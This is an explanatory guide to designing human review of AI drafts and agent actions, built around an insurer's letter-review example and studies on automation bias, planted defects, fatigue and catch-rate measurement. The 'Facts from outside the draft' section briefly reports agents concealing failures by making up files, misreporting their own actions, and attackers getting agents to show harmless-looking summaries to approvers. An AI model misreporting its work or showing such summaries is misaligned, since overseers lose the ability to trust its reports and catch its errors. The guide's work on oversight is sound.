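A question works better than a general warning. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people preferred wording such as "double-check for accuracy" to "AI can make mistakes", though they may not follow the instructions they prefer. The paper also suggests that regular users don't need the same warning with every prompt.

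A question also narrows what the reviewer looks for, as a highlight does. A reviewer who has to answer a question about the deductible may never think about the payment date. Asking what the letter commits the insurer to is safer, because that question covers more than one kind of error.

### An easy way to say no

On many screens, approval takes one click, while rejection means writing an explanation or redoing the work. Beck's participants flagged fewer wrong figures when they also had to type the correct value. Reviewers should be able to reject a draft by clicking once and picking a reason from a short list, leaving someone else to correct it later.

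People also want options besides yes and no. Some users in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent requested approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's platform for building agents, which can offer simple confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action or add context before it runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button beside "Approve" and "Reject". It adds that the agent should wait if nobody responds. If the agent went ahead by default, the easiest choice for a reviewer would be not to respond.

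If rejecting is easier, reviewers will probably reject more sound drafts too. Suppose the insurer's false rejections double from 2% to 4%. That adds about 19 letters a day, which take a little over three hours at ten minutes each. Each extra defect the reviewer catches saves nearly ten hours, so the change breaks even on time if she catches one more defective letter every three days.

### Reviewing a plan, early

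An agent that needs to take 50 small actions can request approval for each one or present one plan covering them all. With a plan, the reviewer makes fewer decisions, and Claude Code users reject a far larger share of plans than of individual commands.

The danger of reviewing only the plan is that the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Even an agent that follows a sensible plan can carry it out badly. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it. Only half of the people whose agent did this noticed. Reviewing the plan couldn't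 have caught this error, since comparing the prices of passes and tickets was the right approach.

Approval of a plan should cover only the actions in it, and software should stop the agent when it tries anything else. Hossain and colleagues apply a stricter version to single actions, in which approval holds only for the exact file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and the system checks again if either changes.

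Gothelf argues in *The Last Cheap Moment* that many reviews come so late that people can only approve the work or start again, so they approve it. Gothelf recommends putting the review just before the step after which changing course takes a lot of work. For Gothelf's own articles, an agent suggests ideas and later outlines the chosen one. Gothelf prefers to review the list of ideas, along with what the agent discarded and why, rather than the outline, which most people would check.

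This is one consultant's untested advice, but it makes sense for long tasks. It matters less for the insurer's letters, which take seconds to draft, so little work is lost if one is thrown away. An early review also can't catch defects introduced later, like the estimated price at the aquarium. Work that is both slow to produce and hard to undo may need a review of the plan and another of the result.

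### Facts from outside the draft

A summary by the drafting model is the easiest thing to put on a review screen, but it can repeat the model's mistakes. One person in the aquarium study also used the agent to order a pizza. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

Agents' accounts of their own work can mislead in more serious ways. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by making up files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a Google DeepMind warning that attackers might get an agent to show harmless-looking summaries to the person approving its actions.

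Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts on their screen from a separate recorder, which logs the commands the agent actually runs and tracks which files were used to produce which others. In the pizza example, the equivalent would be to show the basket itself.

Independent records have gaps and errors too. A claim file may be a day out of date, and software may fetch the wrong customer's policy. When a record is missing, the screen should show that it is missing. A blank space that looks like "no problem found" is worse than no check, because the reviewer will think the check was done.

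### The insurer's letter, before and after

Suppose the insurer's current screen shows the draft reply about storm damage and an "Approve" button. The reviewer has to open the policy summary to check the deductible and the claim file to find out whether anyone has decided the claim. If something is wrong, she has to rewrite the letter herself.

The new screen begins with the customer's message. Below it are the three statements in the draft that commit the insurer to something, each next to the matching record:

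| | Draft letter | Insurer's records |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Approved | No decision yet |
| **Deductible** | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| **Payment** | Next week | No payment scheduled |

The question "Do the records support all three?" appears under the table, followed by the full letter with every difference from the standard wording marked. The "Send" and "Reject" buttons are the same size. "Reject" opens a list of reasons, such as "wrong amount", "not decided yet", "something missing" and "other", and one more click sends the letter to a colleague for correction.

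Ordinary code fetches the right-hand column using the claim number, so that column doesn't depend on the drafting model. The left-hand column is harder to fill, because a program has to find the commitments in free text. It could easily miss a sentence like "you should have the money before your holiday", so the full letter has to stay on the screen.

The reviewer is hardly needed in this example. A program can detect that $1,000 and $5,000 differ and send the letter back, and the insurer should use one for this. Her judgement matters when the records are harder to compare. The policy might have one deductible for wind and another for water, or the claim file might contain a note that it is fine to pay once the roofer's invoice arrives.

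The new screen helps with some kinds of error much more than others:

| Kind of error | Example | Likely effect of the new screen |
|---|---|---|
| Visible on the page | A garbled sentence | Some help if it is in a marked passage, otherwise none |
| Visible only beside the source | The wrong deductible | A large improvement |
| Visible only to someone who knows the rule or the case | A deductible for wind damage applied to a flood | Little help unless the screen shows the rule and she understands it |
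| Omission | No mention of the deadline for sending photographs | None, unless the insurer has listed what the letter must contain |

If the reviewer could always see the policy's deductible, she might catch 77% of wrong deductibles, as in Beck's experiment, instead of the 39% she caught when she opened the policy summary for only half of the letters.

But she may also read the rest of the letter less carefully. Suppose 20 of the 30 daily defects conflict with one of the three records, and on the old screen she catches 60% of both these and the other ten, or 18 in all. With the new screen she catches 77% of the 20, or about 15. If her catch rate for the other ten falls below 26%, she will catch fewer defects in total than before. A fall that large is possible, since the radiologist who relied on the boxes went from finding 67% of the abnormalities on those 12 X-rays to finding 17%.

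Omissions are the hardest errors to prevent through screen design, since people miss many of them even with the source beside the draft. The insurer can write a rule for anything that every letter of a certain type must include, such as the deadline for photographs, but not for whatever a particular customer wanted to know. This customer asked whether the policy covers storm damage to a building. A corrected letter could have the right deductible, the correct claim status and no payment date, and still not answer that question.

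## Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

A well-designed screen helps only if the reviewer looks at it. The insurer can print the correct deductible beside the one in the letter, but a reviewer who has already seen several hundred correct letters may click "Send" without comparing the two. Organisations have tried making reviewers think first, giving them more defects to find, letting them rest, and adding a second reviewer.

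### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing is a remedy for automation bias. It makes reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's, so that they can compare the two. Researchers also use the term for milder measures, such as a delay, that are meant to make people think as they decide.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did about equally well:

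| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with explanation and forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without AI. Forcing didn't improve their overall accuracy. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so forcing probably also made people reject more good suggestions.

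That could still be worthwhile for the insurer. If the same changes carried over to its letters, which is far from certain, the reviewer would catch about six more defects a day and wrongly reject about 48 more sound letters. The extra catches would save about 56 hours. The extra rejections would take about eight hours, and a 30-second wait on every letter would take about another eight. Making her answer first would take longer, because she would have to look up the deductible and the claim before she saw the letter.

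People found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they liked and trusted less. On the full task, which included picking a replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited from the forcing designs.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with less encouraging results. In it, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

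The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who had to commit to an answer first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that forcing people to commit does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

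The answers people gave before seeing the AI's verdict stayed about equally accurate throughout, so many of them must have had the right answer and given it up. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the machine, partly because of the 96% figure.

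The experiment has limits, most of which the researchers point out. More than a third of the participants were students, none of the participants could examine a patient, and the AI got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone. A real fault might be subtler or come and go. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to tell what caused the results in the last block.

The two experiments' results may differ because the AI's mistakes were easier to see in the first. There, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a person who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. In the second, a verdict of "normal" on a heart sound gave doctors nothing to check. Forcing may work best on a screen that also shows the evidence for the AI's answer.

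Neither experiment tested keeping the reviewer's first answer and sending any case where it differs from the machine's to someone else. That would stop her from giving up a correct answer. It would still be slow, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption adds to people's mental load and can make them perform worse. An insurer might therefore use forcing only for letters that refuse a claim.

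### Planting defects to keep reviewers looking

Planted defects are known errors that an organisation puts into the review queue. The organisation can use them to measure the catch rate, but they may also raise it by making defects less rare.

Airports already do this with software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then immediately tells the screener that the threat was fictional. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The usual rate is between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023).

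Laboratory experiments support the idea, with an important restriction. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a rare T. They found more of the Ts in the regular screens when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always had one, and they raised hardly any false alarms.

In another version, students looked for either a T or an O, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the less common kind rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other. This may be because, as eye-tracking showed, students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common planted target but didn't look at more of the screen.

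If the insurer plants wrong deductibles, its reviewer will probably get better at noticing wrong deductibles but not invented payment dates. The insurer can't plant an error that nobody has thought of, so planting errors helps least with unforeseen ones. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might prepare people for a whole category, such as weapons, but they haven't tested this.

The proportion of planted items also matters. In the first experiment, one in six screens was planted, far more than at an airport. To match the experiment, the insurer would need to plant 200 letters a day, which would add more than three hours of reading. Planting 40 a day would add 40 minutes and raise the share of defective letters from 3% to about 7%. Someone also has to write the planted letters, and the software must keep them from reaching customers.

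Evidence from real workplaces is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used planted images detected more threats than those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from these systems are classified.

Planting defects also means deceiving staff. The airports' version seems defensible, because screeners know that some threats are fictional and learn at once which ones. Disclosure doesn't seem to spoil the effect, since planted targets in Becker's last experiment helped whether or not the students learned afterwards which screens had been planted.

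The greater danger may be how managers use the scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers can reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Reviewers who fear the scores have a reason to learn what planted letters look like instead of reading all letters better. Airport screening already has this weakness, because some of its fictional threats look unrealistic.

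### Breaks and shorter sessions

Breaks should help if people miss defects because they have been working too long. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they rest for ten minutes or move to another position. Buser believes the rule comes from laboratory research on vigilance, and tested whether it suits baggage screening.

In the first test, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. The breaks did not change how many threats they found or how many false alarms they raised, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

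Buser then ran a four-month study at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. They chose to stop after 35 minutes on average. Their detection of planted threats fell over a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. They reported no more distress than colleagues on the 20-minute rule. The study suggests that pace matters more than session length. But it doesn't show that everyone could safely work for an hour, because the screeners could stop when they felt tired.

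*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and breaks. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took a typical expert about two hours. They also got faster, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the women they no longer called back did not have cancer, so overall accuracy rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the length of their own sessions.

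An insurer shouldn't expect results quite this good. The experts seem to have become more reluctant to object as they went on, which did no visible harm because they had been calling back so many healthy women. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancer detection also fell by 5%. The insurer's reviewer already rejects only 2% of sound letters, so if she becomes more reluctant to object, she may well miss more defects.

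*Take a break*, a study of two-hour sessions reading breast images, found less fatigue among radiologists who had a break, but no significant change in accuracy. Under the airport rule, the insurer would add more than eight hours of breaks to its nearly 17 hours of daily reading, unless reviewers did other useful work in between. When reviewers set their own pace, it makes more sense to let them stop when they are tired and to avoid quotas that make them rush. A fixed limit is easier to justify for someone watching an agent's log, who can't set the pace.

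Rotation moves people between tasks or teams. Coney recommends passing reviews between teams, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between work with and without AI. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source measures whether rotation helps reviewers catch more errors. Rotation also has a less obvious drawback when it takes drafts away from the doctor who knows the patient.

### A second reviewer

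A second reviewer can catch defects the first one missed. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of defects, together they catch 84%. The insurer's customers would then receive about five defective letters a day instead of 12. The second review would take almost 17 hours a day and produce about 19 more false rejections, but it would pay for itself if it caught just two more defects a day.

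Children's hospitals have long relied on having a second nurse check medication doses, but the second check is often not independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine to children. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. Most of the others were what researchers call primed checks, in which the second nurse already knew something about the first nurse's answer.

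Westbrook and colleagues found that primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

A primed check is weak because the second person tends to confirm what the first one said. If a nurse says "that's five millilitres, isn't it?", her colleague looks for five millilitres. The same thing happens in automation bias, except that the first answer comes from a machine. The second nurse can avoid this bias by working out the dose from the doctor's original order before looking at her colleague's answer.

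*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on watching and interviewing staff on children's wards, describes primed checks as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. Nurses took this shortcut because they were short of time and knew the medicines well. One said of a dose that hadn't changed, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff who had to double-check a drug typically completed one of the seven steps.

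When nurses did a double-check that wasn't required, errors were rarer and less serious, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2020). Nurses may have asked for a real check when they were unsure, or more careful nurses may have asked more often. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking is better than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared hadn't established whether the checks were independent.

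The insurer could easily prime its second reviewer by accident. If she sees only letters that a colleague has approved, she knows the colleague's answer before she starts. She should also receive some that the colleague rejected, without any sign of which are which. England's breast-screening programme has two experts examine each woman's mammograms independently. Even when they work independently, two people may overlook the same things, and Becker and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

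### Warnings, training and pay

Warnings are easy to add, but they don't seem to change much. In one of Buçinca's designs, the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Buser told screeners how common threats would be in each test, but they adjusted their behaviour only after experiencing that rate for about 20 minutes. Likewise, a reviewer who is told that 3% of letters are defective may still go by the letters she sees, which are nearly all sound.

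Training can help reviewers who lack knowledge, such as how companies count emissions, but whether it keeps them alert is less clear. Short courses barely improved the BMJ's referees, and Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about their biases did. Mitchell and colleagues still recommend training reviewers to recognise when their attention is slipping. That would be useful if people can do it, but the doctors who listened to heart sounds mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong.

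The small bonus in Beck's emissions experiment had no meaningful effect. Larger rewards for accuracy might do more, but an organisation has to know which drafts were defective before it can pay for accuracy. Speed is much easier to reward. Elaine Duffus, a bank compliance specialist quoted by American Banker, expects people to defer to the AI when they are rewarded for working quickly. Mitchell and colleagues advise dropping speed targets and keeping approval away from anyone who gains when a draft goes through. Their advice is untested, but it fits the earlier calculation that a reviewer who bears little of the harm has little reason to check.

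### Losing the skill to review

Even a rested, willing and well-paid reviewer can miss a defect because she has forgotten how to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is likely; in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People learn to judge a kind of work mostly by doing that work themselves. Once a machine does it, they practise less, while the remaining defects may be the ones that take the most skill to see.

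The cited evidence on skill loss is suggestive but mixed. An observational study raised the concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after exposure to AI. In a study of essay writers, those who used a language model had weaker connections between brain regions. Developers who oversee coding agents said they became distant from the code they review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Research from the 1990s found that when operators move from doing a task to watching it, they lose track of the situation and struggle to take over.

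Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, which isn't quite the same as reviewing drafts. Brain activity recorded while someone writes an essay doesn't show what they can do a month later, and an observational study of colonoscopies can't rule out other changes at the clinics. So the evidence doesn't fully support the slogan, although the worry behind it is reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, reaches a similar conclusion and adds missing feedback as a cause, since people who never learn about their mistakes can't correct them.

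Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons why adapting is harder, but they don't show that people can't do it.

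New staff may be a bigger problem than experienced staff. The insurer's current reviewers probably wrote letters for years. Someone hired next year may never write one, and so never learn why a deductible for wind damage doesn't apply to a flood.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write smooth drafts instead of correct ones. PredictAP's invoice software retrains every day on clerks' corrections, so it would be exposed to this problem if the clerks stopped correcting errors.

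The usual remedy is to have people regularly do some cases without the machine. If the insurer's staff wrote one letter in 50 from scratch, at ten minutes each, that would take a little over three hours a day. Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer first might also preserve skill, though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. How much the insurer should spend on preserving skill depends on what it needs its reviewers to do, since deciding which deductible applies takes much more skill than comparing two figures.

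The costs below are for the insurer's 1,000 letters a day:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, or waiting | Automation bias | Mixed: it helped online participants but not medical staff | About 8 hours a day for a 30-second wait, more for answering first |
| Planted defects | Rare defects | Good in the laboratory, but only for the kinds planted; thin at work | About 40 minutes a day for 40 letters, plus writing them |
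| Fixed breaks | Fatigue and the vigilance decrement | Good for comfort; no gain in accuracy in self-paced inspection | Up to 8 hours a day |
| Rotation | Complacency and fatigue | Untested advice | Handovers, and lost knowledge of the case |
| Independent second reviewer | Defects that one person misses | Moderate; primed checks showed no benefit | About 17 hours a day, plus false rejections |
| Warnings | Complacency | Weak | Almost nothing |
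| Training | Missing knowledge | Weak for short courses | Staff time |
| Pay for accuracy | Too little effort | A small bonus had no effect; larger ones are untested | The bonus, and finding out who was right |
| Some cases without the machine | Loss of skill | Plausible but untested | About 3 hours a day for one letter in 50 |

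## Testing whether the review improves the result

Few remedies for inattention have good evidence from real workplaces, so an organisation has to test whether its own review works. It can't tell this from the figures it already has. The insurer's log records how many letters the reviewer approved, but that number barely changes when her catch rate falls.

The edit rate, the share of drafts a reviewer changes, has a similar flaw because it counts necessary and unnecessary changes alike. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 letters, 30 of them defective, and each change 37. The first corrects 27 defective letters and rewrites ten sound ones, while the second corrects seven and rewrites 30. Both have an edit rate of 3.7%, but the first misses three defective letters and the second misses 23. A falling edit rate could mean that the drafts have improved, that the reviewer is tired, or that she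 has stopped adjusting the wording to her own taste.

### What to measure

A useful test measures what share of errors reviewers catch, how often they reject good drafts, how long they spend on each draft, and the defect rate of the letters customers receive.

The catch rate is the share of planted defects that reviewers catch. These defects should resemble the drafting software's own mistakes, so copying real defects from past audits into new letters works well. They should also include several kinds, because reviewers catch some kinds far more often than others.

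Auditing a random sample of the letters that go out estimates their defect rate and may reveal kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant. Lijo recommends auditing blind and comparing work done with and without the tool under test. Here the tool is the review, so the auditor shouldn't know which letters a reviewer has seen.

To count false rejections, a second person reads the drafts the reviewer rejected or changed and decides which were sound. The software can record the time spent on each letter, but the insurer should exclude letters left open while the reviewer was at lunch.

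### How many defects to plant

If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* planted defects, the usual 95% interval for her true catch rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 60 catches out of 100, this gives 50% to 70%. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate formula, gives 50% to 69%. So the insurer would know that its reviewer misses about a third to half of the planted defects, enough to show that she needs help.

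At ten planted defects a day, this takes ten working days. The share of defective letters in the queue rises only from 3% to 4%, which probably won't change how she works. (An insurer that plants defects to keep her alert wants the opposite, and has to plant many more.)

Catch rates for each kind of defect are much less certain. Here is an invented result for 25 defects of each kind:

| Kind of planted defect | Caught | 95% interval |
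|---|---|---|
| Visible on the page | 22 of 25 | 70% to 96% |
| Visible only beside the source | 19 of 25 | 57% to 89% |
| Visible only to someone who knows the rule or the case | 8 of 25 | 17% to 52% |
| Omission | 11 of 25 | 27% to 63% |

The overall rate of 60% also depends on planting equal numbers of each kind of defect. If the audit finds that only 10% of the software's real defects are visible on the page, and the other three kinds make up 30% each, the reviewer's catch rate on real defects is about 54%.

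Confirming an improvement takes longer. Suppose a new screen raises the catch rate from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the insurer would need about 350 planted defects before the change and another 350 after it. At ten a day, that is 35 working days each time. A small office can't realistically do this, and would do better to look for large effects or share results with similar offices.

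### When review adds more defects than it removes

A reviewer can also make letters worse. She might look at the line for water damage by mistake and "correct" a wind deductible that was right. Some false rejections only waste time, but others cause a sound letter to go out with a mistake. The insurer's reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound letters. If half of these end up with a new mistake, she spoils 1% of all sound letters.

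Let *d* be the defect rate before review, *c* the catch rate (as in the first formulas) and *s* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer spoils. The defect rate after review is

$$d' = (1-c)\,d + s\,(1-d)$$

If 3% of drafts are defective, and reviewers catch 60% of those but spoil 1% of the good ones, review lowers the defect rate from 3% to about 2.2%. Missed defects contribute 1.2 percentage points of that and spoiled letters 0.97. If the software improves until only 1% of drafts are defective, missed defects contribute 0.4 points and spoiled letters 0.99, so review raises the rate from 1% to about 1.4%.

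It does harm whenever *d′* is greater than *d*, which happens when the reviewer spoils more letters than she corrects:

$$s\,(1-d) > c\,d$$

The two sides are equal at

$$d^* = \frac{s}{s+c} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.60} \approx 1.6\%$$

Below this point, customers would receive fewer defective letters if nobody reviewed the drafts. This can happen even if the reviewer is as good as before, because better software leaves her fewer defective letters to correct and slightly more defect-free ones to spoil.

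In practice the turning point will move. If the low-prevalence effect cuts her catch rate to 40%, the turning point rises to 2.4%, though she may also spoil fewer letters as she becomes more reluctant to object. The turning point also depends on severity, falling to 0.8% if a spoiled letter does only half as much harm as an ordinary defect.

The insurer also has to count the time review takes. At a defect rate of 3%, this is about 1,370 minutes a day, including ten minutes for each of the 37 letters the reviewer rejects. Review prevents about eight defective letters a day, which works out to around 165 minutes for each one. A defective letter that goes out takes up 600 minutes of the insurer's time, so the review is still worthwhile. At a defect rate of 2%, preventing one defective letter takes about 600 minutes, so the review only just breaks even.

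Auditing finished letters is a slow way to discover this kind of harm. If an auditor finds 11 defects in 500 reviewed letters, the rate is 2.2%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.9%, which includes the 3% defect rate the insurer would have had without review.

A quicker method is to compare only the letters the reviewer changes, since the rest are the same before and after. The insurer can save the original of every changed letter and give an auditor both versions, without revealing which came first. In four days the reviewer will change about 148 letters. Typically she will have corrected about 72 defective ones and spoiled about 39 sound ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. This method can't count the defects she missed, so the insurer still needs the planted defects.

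### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together in many kinds of work. It measured differences in standard deviations to pool experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

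In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a reviewer does. The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to do better when creating something (0.19), though that improvement could be due to chance.

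In a newer replication, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The replication doesn't support the idea that this shortfall might be fading, which the earlier analysis had suggested by finding no clear gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

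Only 171 of the new results included a test of the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses may make pairs look slightly worse than they are, because they compare each pair with the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be partly luck. Still, the overall result has been the same across two quite different generations of AI.

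Two tasks from a single experiment show how the pair can succeed or fail. People judged photographs of birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | At least one right, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column is calculated, not measured in the experiment. It suggests that both pairs could have beaten the AI by a wide margin. The people who judged birds mostly picked the right answer when they disagreed with the AI, while those who judged hotel reviews did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

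### Experts who weigh the evidence badly

Even professionals find it difficult to know when to trust their own judgment. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring describes an experiment from work with Agarwal and colleagues in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than if they had followed it. Some overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The main reason was that they greatly overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

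In the other experiment, the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists, yet access to it didn't improve their accuracy on average. They made a different mistake, giving too little weight to the AI's evidence while judging their own about right. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, raising the chance to 25%. If the AI raises its estimate because of the same shadow, the radiologist learns nothing new from it. But if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence and triples the odds again, she gets 50%. In the experiment, radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, which fits the explanation that they count the same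 evidence twice.

An insurer's reviewer could make the same mistake with an automated checker. If the checker flags a letter for the same unusual phrase that made her suspicious, she still has only one reason for doubt, and the flag shouldn't make her twice as sure.

### A strong model and an average result

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how people's work changes as the AI helping them gets better. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as interpreting data or writing a report. Some worked alone, and others had one of 13 language models of varying strength. Experts graded the results on a seven-point scale.

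On tasks that didn't require outside tools, people averaged 3.52 working alone and 4.34 working with AI. The strength of the model made no detectable difference to the grades of people using AI, but it made a large difference when the models worked alone. The weaker models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7, so people improved on them. The best models scored above 6, higher than the average for people with AI.

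Merali concludes that people actively degraded the strongest models' work. That may be right, but the participants used a chatbot as they liked rather than reviewing finished drafts. Some may have asked it for help with only part of a task and never seen the answer that would have scored a 6. Participants also earned the same bonus for a 5 as for a 7, so they had little reason to aim for the top grade. The experiment shows that giving someone an excellent model doesn't guarantee excellent work, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a reviewer edits an excellent draft. An insurer can test that directly by comparing the versions before and after review.

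### When the pair beats both

Let *m* be the machine's accuracy, *a* the share of all cases in which the person corrects its mistake, and *b* the share in which she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The pair's accuracy is

$$m + a - b$$

The reviewed result is better than the machine's alone if *a* is greater than *b*. The difference, *a* − *b*, was plus 17 points for birds and minus 4 for hotel reviews. The same condition gives the insurer's turning point, with *cd* in place of *a* and *s*(1 − *d*) in place of *b*.

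The test should also compare reviewed drafts with letters that people write without software. Suppose the insurer's clerks make a mistake in 2% of the letters they write themselves. Reviewed drafts, at 2.2%, are more accurate than unreviewed drafts but slightly less accurate than the clerks' own letters. The insurer may still prefer reviewed drafts because they take much less time, but it shouldn't claim that they are more accurate than the clerks' letters. To measure the clerks' own error rate, it has to audit some letters they wrote without software.

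*a* can be large only if the person is right in cases where the machine is wrong, which requires her to have information the machine lacks, or at least to make different mistakes. *b* can be small only if she recognises the cases where the machine's answer is better than hers. Feedback probably helps with this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the earlier analysis and found that most of the studies gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains where people got such feedback, and with losses where they didn't. The pattern is tentative, but it is another reason to tell reviewers promptly about the planted defects they missed.

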